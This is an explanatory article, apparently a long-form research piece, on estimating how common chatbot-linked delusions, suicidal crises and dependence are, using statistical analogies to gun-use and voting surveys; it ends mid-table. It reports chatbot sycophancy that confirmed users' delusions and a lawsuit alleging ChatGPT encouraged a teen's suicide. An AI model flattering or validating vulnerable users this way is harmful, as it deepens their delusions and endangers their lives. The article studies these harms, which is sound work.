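# Estimating how common rare chatbot harms are from second-hand and proxy reports

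## What is being counted and why it is hard to count

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's own count. Most of this use is mundane, but families, journalists and clinicians have described people who became deluded, suicidal or cut off from others during long exchanges with a chatbot. The aim is to estimate how many such people there are.

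Nobody knows how often chatbots trigger or worsen psychosis, and the published figures vary widely. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 11% of people who used AI for mental health support said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found 28, or 0.013%, whose psychotic symptoms a chatbot seemed to have made worse.

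Eleven percent is more than 800 times 0.013%. Some of that gap is surely error, but much of it comes from counting different things in different people. The UK survey recorded what people said about themselves, OpenAI looked for signs in a week of conversations, and the Vanderbilt team judged what clinicians had written over nearly three and a half years.

### The harms at issue

Delusions have drawn the most attention. The DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, defines them as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Mills Rodrigo describes a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security. Another man, otherwise stable, decided that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting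 off relatives. His nephew, Etienne Brisson, founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that had gathered almost 450 accounts of such episodes by June 2026. Nobody can turn that count into a rate, because people volunteer the accounts and they are not drawn from a defined population.

Suicidal crises range from thoughts to plans, attempts and deaths. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life.

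Dependence is the vaguest of these harms. The serious form is reliance on an AI companion (a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner) at the cost of other relationships. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence. A subset of the most isolated participants drove this pattern. However, people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. The word "dependence" also covers a much milder reliance, which may be worrying but has little to do with no longer seeing friends. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national US poll from May 2026 in which 39% of language model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

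### A label without a diagnosis

Newspapers call many of the delusional cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a broad term for a clinically significant distortion of reality, mainly in the form of delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is a descriptive label with no diagnostic criteria. Hudon and Stip (2025) use it that way in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, without making a causal claim. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

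"AI psychosis" is hard to count because it has no agreed case definition, the rule that decides what counts as a case. In Harvard University's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, complains that any case in which AI plays some part now gets the label. After reading the news, he expected a surge of patients but did not see one.

Even an agreed definition would not settle every case. Psychiatrists use the term "over-valued idea" for a belief that a person holds deeply and out of proportion to the evidence, but that falls short of a delusion, as a psychiatry resident explains on the LessWrong page *Folie à machine*. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot has helped him make a discovery in physics could be deluded, over-invested or just mistaken. Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message, with positive and negative examples,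 and then labelled a sample by hand. Agreement among the human labellers was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for this kind of work, but labellers applying the same definitions to the same text still disagreed fairly often.

### Shown, worsened, caused

The size of a count depends even more on whether it includes symptoms that people show to a chatbot, symptoms that the chatbot worsens, or symptoms that it causes. Someone already ill may show a symptom by typing out a paranoid belief. The chatbot may worsen the symptom, for instance by agreeing with the belief or keeping the person up all night. It causes a symptom if the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

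Torous and two co-authors have proposed a useful typology of the roles a chatbot can play. It is a catalyst when it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, and an amplifier when it worsens symptoms in someone with such a history. It is a co-author when it helps develop a harmful story that the user then acts on, and an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably have developed without the chatbot.

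OpenAI's 0.07% is a measure of symptoms shown, so it includes people whose illness ChatGPT neither caused nor worsened. The case report that quotes this figure describes a psychosis that a substance induced and a chatbot then corroborated. Such a patient belongs in a count of symptoms shown, and perhaps of symptoms worsened, but not of symptoms caused by a chatbot. Lee reports that researchers at Vanderbilt classed 18 of their 28 patients as amplified and only 3 as catalysed, so a headline about psychosis caused by chatbots would rest on those 3 patients.

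Even these classes have unclear boundaries. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, the 61% that Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. Eighteen of the 28 were classed as "amplified", so at least seven patients were in both groups. Whether a first-episode patient has a history of psychosis for a chatbot to amplify depends on whether the odd beliefs of the preceding weeks count as history.

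Causation is even harder to establish across a whole population. People developed psychosis every year before chatbots existed, and now that about half of American adults use chatbots, many who develop it will be users by coincidence. A researcher has to know how many such cases to expect before attributing any surplus to chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated conversations.

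### The vocabulary of counting

Prevalence is the share of a given population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. Incidence is the number of new cases in that population over a given period. If ten people in a town fall ill each month and each stays ill for ten months, incidence is ten a month and prevalence settles at about 100 of the town's residents. A suicidal crisis may pass in days while dependence may last for years, so the two could have the same incidence but very different prevalence.

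Any method of finding cases also misses some real cases and counts some false ones. Suppose a survey asks 100,000 people one yes-or-no question, and 100 of them have had a chatbot-related delusion.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Answer "no" | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the question identifies, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the question leaves out, here 98,901 of 99,900, or 99%. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that come from true cases, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%.

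If the true prevalence of a harm is 0.1%, even a question with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives an estimate of 1.1% when every "yes" is counted as a case. Almost all of the error comes from the 999 people in every 1,000 who are not cases, about 1% of whom wrongly answer "yes".

### Rarity, stigma and loss of insight

That table already shows one obstacle, which is that the harms are rare. When almost nobody has been harmed, even a tiny error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. Surveys also find few real cases. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) interviewed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a normal size for a poll. If a harm affects one person in 1,000, a sample that size will contain one case on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues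 (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. At the same rate, their sample would contain about five cases on average, but chance could easily make it two or nine.

Stigma is a second obstacle, because people under-report what embarrasses them, and intimacy with a chatbot embarrasses many. About half of young adults with AI romantic companions hide that use from their partners, according to Leodex's *Study: Half of Young Adults Hide AI Romantic Companion Use From Partners*. A partner who does not know about the companion cannot report it, so second-hand accounts may miss the same people as self-reports.

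Delusions also differ from most things that surveys measure because they involve a loss of insight, so a deluded person may not know that there is anything to report. Someone who believes he has found a threat to national security will honestly answer "no" when an interviewer asks about false beliefs. The chatbot may also be confirming the belief. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Those logs came from 19 people, and either the users or their family members had reported the harm. Such a study is likely to miss people who are still deluded if no relative has noticed.

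Different harms are hard to count for different reasons. People in a suicidal crisis usually know it, and are more likely to stay silent out of shame than because they don't recognize the problem. People who depend on a companion chatbot may describe that dependence as a happy friendship. Deaths can't be counted by surveying the people who were harmed.

### How many people use chatbots for company or support

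Even the number of people exposed is hard to estimate. Bodner and colleagues found estimates from 3% to 70% for the share of AI users who use it for mental health. Their weighted average is 27%, but they note that the surveys behind it may use different denominators, since some report a share of AI users and others a share of all adults. The estimates also vary with survey quality, as polls that verified respondents' identities averaged 19%, while online polls with no stated verification averaged 36%.

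The firmest figures for American adults come from Pew's February 2026 survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Ten percent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. A survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, at almost the same time put use related to mental health or emotional well-being at 16%, according to the survey list compiled by Bodner and colleagues. KFF's slightly broader wording may explain a good part of the difference.

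Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), published three months later, gives a much higher figure. It found that 27% of adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of those users consider the bot a friend. The center's full report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), lists seven uses that it treats as companionship-related, including asking for personal advice and amusing oneself as well as companionship when lonely and romantic chat. The 27% is therefore compatible with Pew's 4%, which is the more useful starting point for work on serious dependence.

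The period covered makes a similar difference to estimates in Britain. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 33% of 2,000 people had used AI for emotional purposes over the past year, though only 5% had used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes weekly.

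Pew found that 12% of US teens use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Moore and colleagues list one survey in which 52% of US teens regularly used chatbots for companionship, and another in which 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. The 42% figure does not measure prevalence, because many respondents may know the same teenager with a companion.

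### Which population goes underneath

Pew's 10% is a share of all adults. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of adults do not use chatbots, so the same people make up about 20% of chatbot users. That is not so far from the 31% of regular users in Britain who turn to language models for personal and emotional support, according to Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK*.

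Rates of harm shift in the same way, and by more. Suppose that 40 of every 100,000 American adults came to serious harm, and that all 40 used chatbots for both emotional support and companionship. Using Pew's shares, the rate would be 0.04% of adults, 0.08% of chatbot users, 0.4% of those who seek emotional support and 1% of those who seek companionship. If ten of the 40 reached a psychiatric service with 5,000 patients, the service would report a rate of 0.2%. In that case the numerator changes as well as the denominator, because a clinic can count only the people who come to it and whose chatbot use somebody records.

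Some of the people harmed by chatbots were probably not looking for comfort. Brisson estimates, from stories sent to the Human Line Project, that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If that is roughly right, a study limited to people who seek support from chatbots may miss most of the delusions.

The UK survey's 11% is also a share of only those respondents who used AI for mental health. Bodner and colleagues put that group at 37% of the 2,000 respondents, so the 11% comes to about 80 people, or 4% of the whole sample. It would still be extraordinary if chatbots had triggered or worsened psychosis in 4% of adults, and that rate is hard to reconcile with how little of this Torous has seen in his clinic.

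Some percentages are shares of clinicians rather than of users or patients. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters of psychologists have patients who discuss AI in therapy. That would be true even if each of those psychologists had only one such patient.

### Six routes to an estimate

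Researchers can ask a sample of people whether they have suffered the harm. They can also ask respondents about someone else, usually a relative or friend, because respondents may have noticed harm that the person cannot see or will not admit. With network scale-up, researchers estimate the size of a hidden group from how many of its members respondents say they know, as one blogger did for AI psychosis by surveying readers. In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, and researchers estimate how common the sensitive item is by comparing groups whose lists did and did not include it. Companies can run automatic classifiers over their users' conversations and count the accounts that show signs of distress. Clinicians can search medical records for patients whose notes mention a chatbot.

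## Direct survey questions and why they miscount rare events

When a survey asks a sample of the public whether a chatbot has harmed them in some rare way, false "yes" answers can far outnumber true ones. A short formula gives the size of the resulting error.

### How a small error becomes a large overcount

Call the true prevalence p. True cases make up a share p of the sample and say "yes" at a rate equal to the sensitivity. Everyone else makes up a share 1 − p and says "yes" by mistake at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives the apparent prevalence, which is the share of the whole sample that answers "yes":

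apparent prevalence = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

In the earlier example of chatbot-related delusions, the true prevalence is 0.1% and 1% of non-cases wrongly say "yes". If 70% of true cases say "yes" instead of 80%, they contribute 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.07% of the sample. The non-cases contribute 0.01 × 0.999, or almost exactly 1%. The survey estimate is therefore 1.07%, more than ten times the true prevalence.

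The survey's figure also changes very little with the true rate of harm. If delusions became twice as common, it would rise from 1.07% to 1.14%, and if chatbots had never made anyone deluded, it would still be 1%. A poll of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points at that level, so it would almost certainly not detect the doubling.

### Correcting the figure

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that turns the formula round. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines of algebra:

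p = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false "yes" answers expected if nobody were a case. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the result to account for cases the question missed. In the example, this gives 0.00069 ÷ 0.69, which is 0.1%, the right answer.

It is the right answer only because the example supplies the exact specificity. Here is what the correction gives for the same survey result, with sensitivity still at 70%, if the researcher believes something slightly different:

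| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | below zero |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.24% |
| 99.5% | 0.82% |
| 99.9% | 1.39% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters far less. If the researcher assumed a sensitivity of 50% or 90% instead of 70%, the estimate would be 0.14% or 0.08%.

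Researchers usually estimate the specificity with a validation study, in which they put the question to people whose true state they already know from another source. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, a validation study with 1,000 confirmed non-cases would leave a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points on the corrected figure, more than four times the prevalence in the example. Reducing that part of the uncertainty to plus or minus 0.05 points would take about 330,000 confirmed non-cases.

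Their own example shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on one person's result. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. That false positive lowered the estimated specificity to 96.9% and the corrected prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been about 5.6%.

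The same problem caused a public dispute in 2020 over a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of the 3,330 residents tested, 50 (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting the sample to resemble the county, the researchers estimated a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%, which implied at least 50 times as many infections as the official count. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, re-examined the evidence on the test's accuracy. The test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 samples known to be negative, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. But 401 samples are too few to rule out a rate of 1.5%, and at that rate 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 50 positives. When Gelman and Carpenter included this uncertainty in the calculation, their 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%.

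Answers to survey questions about chatbot harm are harder to check than the results of that antibody test. No laboratory test can detect a delusion, so clinicians would have to interview hundreds or thousands of people who said "no" as well as those who said "yes".

### Two and a half million defensive gun uses

Criminologists have argued about this problem since the 1990s, when they began disputing how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. For *Armed Resistance to Crime*, Kleck and Gertz (1995) surveyed 4,977 adults anonymously by telephone. Interviewers asked whether the respondent or anyone else in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, "even if it was not fired", and then whether this had happened in the past 12 months. People who said "yes" had to describe the incident in detail, and supervisors called them all back. About 1.33% of adults reported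 personally using a gun against someone in the past year. That is only about 66 respondents, but scaled up to the country it gives roughly 2.5 million uses a year. Excluding doubtful cases lowered the estimate to about 2.2 million.

The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the federal government runs in about 50,000 households, gives an annual figure of about 116,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 22, according to *Firearms and Violence* (2005), the National Research Council's outside review of the evidence.

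Part of the gap comes from who is asked about defending themselves. The federal survey first asks people whether they have been victims of certain crimes in the past six months. It asks only those who say yes what they did to protect themselves, and it never asks them directly about a gun. Kleck and Gertz argue that this misses most defensive uses. The interviewers are government employees who know each respondent's name and address, and people who drew a gun in the street would often have to admit to carrying it illegally. In an experiment described by the National Research Council, McDowall and colleagues put both sets of questions to the same 3,006 people. The federal questions produced about a third as many reports as the other set. If that result carried over to the national surveys, a gap of about sevenfold would remain.

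David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, published a critique in 1997 based on the arithmetic above. In one of his examples, 0.04% of adults actually use a gun defensively in a year, which is two people in a sample of 5,000. If 1.3% of the others falsely say "yes", they add 64 more, and the survey's estimate almost exactly matches Kleck and Gertz's. Hemenway thought that people might claim a defensive use to look heroic, and noted that some people also tell pollsters they have had contact with alien spacecraft.

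He also checked the survey against outside totals. Its results implied that armed residents had confronted more burglars than the federal survey's count of burglaries of occupied homes. *The gun debate's new mythical number*, by Cook and colleagues, makes a similar comparison: 2.5 million defensive uses is nearly twice the 1.3 million crimes they thought were committed with a firearm each year.

Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that every survey contains false positives, which matter only if they outnumber the false negatives. Someone inventing a gun use had to give as many as 19 consistent answers, while someone hiding one only had to say "no". They also rejected the outside totals, because people who break the law while defending themselves have good reason to stay out of official crime figures.

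In their own illustration, 96 people in a sample of 5,000 have really used a gun and half of them hide it, while only ten people make a use up. True prevalence is then 1.92%, which is higher than the survey found. (Kleck and Gertz give the measured rate in this illustration as 1.32%, but their counts come to 1.16%.)

Hemenway's example and this one start from nearly the same survey result, but their final figures differ almost fiftyfold. Much of the difference comes from the assumed share of non-users who wrongly say "yes" (1.3% or 0.2%), which nobody had measured.

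The best part of Kleck and Gertz's reply is its evidence from drug testing. Among 114 people under arrest, hair tests showed that 85 had used cocaine. Sixty-one of the 85 denied it, and nobody who tested negative claimed to have used it. This is strong evidence that people hide illegal behaviour, but only 29 people tested negative and could have made a false claim, which is too few to show that people almost never invent such behaviour. Finding no false claims among 29 people is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%, and even a 1% rate would be enough to invalidate the estimate.

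They also cited a later national survey that produced an estimate of 2.45 million uses. The agreement shows that the first result was not due to chance in sampling. However, if 1% of people wrongly say "yes" to a question, about 1% will probably do so in the next survey that asks it.

The National Research Council concluded that there was no factual basis for deciding which way the reporting errors ran. The outside totals make 2.5 million hard to believe, even if a great deal of crime goes unrecorded, but they do not show that 116,000 is right. Both sides made points about method that apply to surveys of chatbot harm. Detailed follow-up questions weed out false claims. An opening question that limits who is asked the next one, as in the federal survey, also reduces false claims because fewer non-cases can answer wrongly. However, it misses people who conceal what the opening question asks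 about, since they are never asked the second question.

### Old events in a recent window

Some false positives are real events reported with the wrong date. Survey researchers use the term telescoping for when a person remembers an event as more recent than it was and reports it as falling within the recall period, the stretch of time that the question covers. If people asked about the past 12 months also included everything from the three months before that, they would report 15 months of events as 12, an overcount of 25%. The same error would add 50% with a six-month recall period and only 5% with a five-year period.

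Repeat interviews reduce telescoping, where people report older incidents as recent. The federal crime survey interviews the same households every six months, so respondents can date incidents relative to the previous interview, and interviewers can spot incidents the household has already reported. Kleck and Gertz interviewed people only once. They argued that forgetting lowers estimates more than telescoping raises them, because their one-year question gave a higher annual figure than their five-year question. Forgetting could explain that difference, but so could telescoping, which inflates estimates for shorter periods more. A fixed share of false "yes" answers could also explain it, because dividing them over five years gives a smaller annual figure.

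Telescoping could matter a good deal in surveys about chatbot harms, because a frightening episode stays vivid and many people would have trouble saying whether it happened in the past year or shortly before that. Researchers would come much closer to measuring incidence if they interviewed the same people every six months and counted only episodes that were new since the last interview.

### Citizens who ticked the wrong box

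Telescoping requires a real event, but in another case the false positives may have come from people clicking the wrong answer. In 2014 Richman, Chattha and Earnest used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large American survey, to estimate how many non-citizens vote in US elections. They found that a small share did, and their result received a lot of attention.

Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, answered in 2015 that accidental wrong answers could account for the whole finding. If 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens take a survey and 0.1% of people tick the wrong box on citizenship, about 19 citizens will be counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, 13 of those 19 will be voters, and the survey will show that about 2.5% of "non-citizens" voted even if no real non-citizen did. An error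 rate of one in 1,000 is excellent for survey research. It does no harm to the estimate for citizens, but there are so few non-citizens that 19 misclassified citizens can badly distort the estimate for them.

Ansolabehere and colleagues could test this because the survey had interviewed some of the same people in both 2010 and 2012. Twenty people said they were citizens the first time and non-citizens the second, a change we would expect few people to make in two years. Official voting records showed that three of the 20 had voted in 2010. Another 85 people said they were non-citizens both times, and none of them had voted in 2010. The researchers concluded that the likely rate of voting among non-citizens was zero.

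That goes a little too far, because none out of 85 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Also, only three of the 20 people who changed their answer voted, when about 14 should have if they were ordinary citizens who had misclicked. Some may have been non-citizens who ticked the wrong box the first time.

Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) accepted that small errors can badly bias estimates for small groups, but defended their result. *Non-Citizen Voting Revisited* (2020) goes through the counts in Richman's reply. Of 47 people who called themselves non-citizens in both 2010 and 2012, five had a confirmed voter registration in 2012 and one had voted. Of 16 who said so in three successive surveys, one was registered in 2014 and none had voted. These samples are too small to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1% or 2%.

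Surveys of chatbot harm could easily check for misclicks by asking the same question again in a second interview. If one person in 1,000 reports a chatbot-related delusion by misclicking, only about one in a million will do it both times. But a second interview won't catch people who misunderstand the question, because they will probably misunderstand it again.

### Careless, joking and automated respondents

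Many surveys about AI use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for money. Some members rush through without reading, some give silly answers for fun, and some lie about who they are to qualify. Kleck and Gertz themselves assumed that most people who report UFOs to pollsters are having a little fun with the interviewer.

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, an online panel, and paid each of them $4. They removed the 44 respondents (4.4%) who answered carelessly enough to fail at least one of two attention checks. Such checks catch people who don't read the questions, but not those who read them carefully and give false answers as a joke.

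Even a few people who answer at random can greatly inflate an estimate of something rare. On a five-point scale where "agree" and "strongly agree" both count as a "yes", a person who clicks at random says "yes" 40% of the time. If just 1% of the remaining sample did this, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to every item, which is four times the true prevalence in the earlier example. Researchers can measure the problem by including a question to which nobody could truthfully say "yes", and some list experiments include placebo items for a similar reason.

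Since 2025 researchers have also worried that some respondents are not people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and found that its answers were coherent enough to pass for a person's. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. This result doesn't show how many such agents are filling in surveys.

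Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the answer, employs two of that study's authors and one author of the Rothschild reply. Still, Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called it rigorous. She thinks the broader problem is organised fraud by people, who sometimes use language models to write their answers.

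The findings are compatible, since a threat can be real and still uncommon. AI agents have improved quickly since Westwood's test, so a reassuring result from early 2026 may not hold for long. It is also unclear whether AI-written answers would raise or lower an estimate of chatbot harm. An agent imitating a typical adult would deny having delusions, which would slightly lower the estimate, while an agent trying to qualify for a paid study of people harmed by chatbots would claim to have them, which would raise it.

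### People who hide the harm or cannot see it

These errors all add cases, but shame and loss of insight cause surveys to miss cases. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 experiments on ways to make survey answers more honest. It distinguishes impression management, in which people knowingly give a false answer to look better, from self-deception, in which people believe their own inaccurate answer.

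A promise of anonymity may reduce impression management. Someone ashamed of having planned suicide after talking to a chatbot might admit it on a screen but not to an interviewer. Anonymity is much less likely to help a survey detect delusions, because a deluded person who answers "no" is not hiding anything.

A survey overcounts when more non-cases say "yes" than true cases say "no", and undercounts when fewer do. For any pair of error rates, the two errors cancel out at some prevalence, and the survey overcounts when the true prevalence is lower than that.

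| Non-cases who say "yes" | True cases who say "no" | Survey overcounts if true prevalence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 72% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.14% |

The 72% in the table is the share of cocaine users who denied it in the study that Kleck and Gertz cited. The third row shows that even if everyone who was harmed answers "no", a 1% rate of false "yes" answers produces an overcount whenever the harm affects fewer than about one person in 100. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which analyses a later national telephone survey, makes the same point about guns.

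For chatbot-related delusions in the general public, false positives almost certainly outnumber missed cases, however many deluded people fail to recognise their condition. Concealment matters more for harms that are common in the group being surveyed. If 5% of a group had been through a suicidal crisis and 72% of them hid it, and 1% of the rest falsely answered "yes", a survey would show about 2.4%, less than half the true figure. The same question can therefore overcount a harm in a national poll and undercount it in a psychiatric clinic.

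### What surveys of delusions have asked

Buck and Maheux's July 2025 survey is the most detailed attempt to ask people directly about delusion-like experiences with AI. After exclusions, it had 952 respondents, of whom 846 had used generative AI. A standard 21-item screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis put 241 of these users at elevated risk and 605 at low risk. A high score means a clinician would be more likely to find a real risk of psychosis, but it is not a diagnosis.

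The users then said how far they agreed with 16 statements about AI. In the elevated-risk group, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed, depending on the statement. In the low-risk group it was between 2.8% and 14.7%. The range is wide because the statements are very different, as a selection shows:

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |
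| AI systems use data from their users to influence world events | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| AI communicates things to me that only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI is being used by others to harm me | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| AI helps me learn how people are spying on or monitoring me | 13.3% | 3.3% |

The first statement, which drew the most agreement, is about the politics of technology, and many people without psychosis might agree with it. The second is close to an ordinary complaint about social media. Someone who had asked a chatbot how advertisers track people could truthfully agree with the last one. The statement about messages that only the respondent can understand is much closer to a symptom, but someone who agrees with it might just mean that the chatbot knows the details of their work.

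None of the 16 statements covers whether a belief began before the person used a chatbot, whether the chatbot strengthened it, or whether any harm followed. At best, then, they measure symptoms shown, and the percentages are not rates of AI psychosis. Buck and Maheux say their data cannot show whether these interactions do harm or good, and they warn that people on Prolific may use AI more than other young adults do.

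Counting each agreement as a case would give a rate that is hard to believe. Across both groups, 50 of the 846 users (5.9%) agreed that others were using AI to harm them, which is over 80 times OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things, but a false "yes" rate of a few percent would explain much of the gap, and nobody has checked these answers against clinical interviews.

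The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the percentages. If careless clicking added the same few points to both groups, the difference between them would not change, and on several statements agreement was at least 14 points higher in the elevated-risk group. However, the screening questionnaire also asks about strange experiences, so people who tend to say "yes" to everything would be placed in the elevated-risk group and then agree with the statements about AI as well. This habit may explain some of the association, although it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

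The UK survey that produced the 11% figure for triggered or worsened psychosis comes closer to asking about harm, but respondents had to know what a symptom of psychosis is and work out what caused it. If they took "psychosis" to include anxiety or a few bad nights, that could account for a figure as high as 11%, which misclicks alone would not.

### What surveys of dependence have asked

Direct questions should work better for dependence, because it is probably more common. If 5% of users were seriously dependent on a companion chatbot, 70% of them said so, and 1% of other users wrongly said they were, the survey would show about 4.5%. That is close enough for most purposes, but the questions asked so far mostly measure something other than dependence.

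Buck and Maheux asked respondents whether they considered any AI system to be a companion, a friend, a therapist, a romantic partner or a sexual partner. Of the 846 users, 37.2% said companion, 35.1% friend, 29.0% therapist, 3.8% romantic partner and 3.1% sexual partner. These are relationship labels, and a student who chats to ChatGPT while revising might call it a companion but not miss it if it disappeared. The share who said "companion" is almost ten times the share who said "romantic partner", so a survey's headline figure could depend heavily on which word it uses.

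The American poll's 39% figure is for growing overly dependent, but the question was about reliance on answers, not on company. Someone with a full social life could say "yes" because they no longer write their own emails. The answer also depends on how much reliance each person thinks is too much, so a conscientious light user may say "yes" when a contented heavy user would not.

To measure serious dependence, researchers would have to ask people what they do. They could ask whether people have tried and failed to cut down, whether they become distressed when the companion is unavailable, and whether they now spend less time with other people because of it. Most people can answer the first two questions about themselves. The third is harder because someone who has slowly drifted away from their friends may not recognize it, and the friends may have noticed first.

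## Asking people about someone they know

There are three ways to ask people about harm to someone else, and they are easy to confuse.

A proxy respondent answers for one particular person, as a parent might for a child. In a count, respondents say how many of the people they know have been harmed, and the researcher divides the total by the number of people the respondents know. A third design asks a yes-or-no question about whether something has happened to "you or someone you know". Newspapers often report the share who say "yes" as if it were a prevalence, which it isn't even when everyone answers correctly.

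Suppose 20 of the 1,000 students at a school have an AI companion. Every student has 20 friends and knows which of them have an AI companion. To keep the arithmetic simple, no two students with companions are friends or share a friend.

| What each student reports | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one friend, chosen at random, has a companion | About 20 "yes" answers from 1,000 students | 2% |
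| How many of their friends have a companion | 400 out of 20,000 friends | 2% |
| Whether they or any friend has a companion | 420 "yes" answers from 1,000 students | 42% |

The question about "you or a friend" double counts, because each student with a companion produces 21 "yes" answers, one from themselves and one from each of their 20 friends. When students instead count their friends, they still include each companion user 20 times, but they include everybody else 20 times as well, so the repetition cancels out.

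Crime researchers can correct for double counting with network sampling, in which people may report crimes against relatives in other households. The interviewer asks how many households could have reported the same victim. If the answer is three, the report counts as a third of a case. Researchers can't weight a bare "yes" this way, because it doesn't show how many affected people the respondent had in mind or how many other people know them.

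### From "someone you know" back to a rate

Real friendships overlap more than those in the imaginary school, and a simple formula allows for that. Call the prevalence p and the number of people a respondent knows d. Suppose that each of those people has the same chance p of being affected, independently of the others. The chance that any one of them is unaffected is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are unaffected is (1 − p)^d. All other respondents know at least one case:

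share answering "yes" = 1 − (1 − p)^d

If the question also covers the respondent, d goes up by one. For the school, the formula then gives 1 − 0.98^21, or about 35%. This is less than 21 × 2% = 42% because some students have two friends with companions but can say "yes" only once.

| True prevalence | People known | Share who know at least one case |
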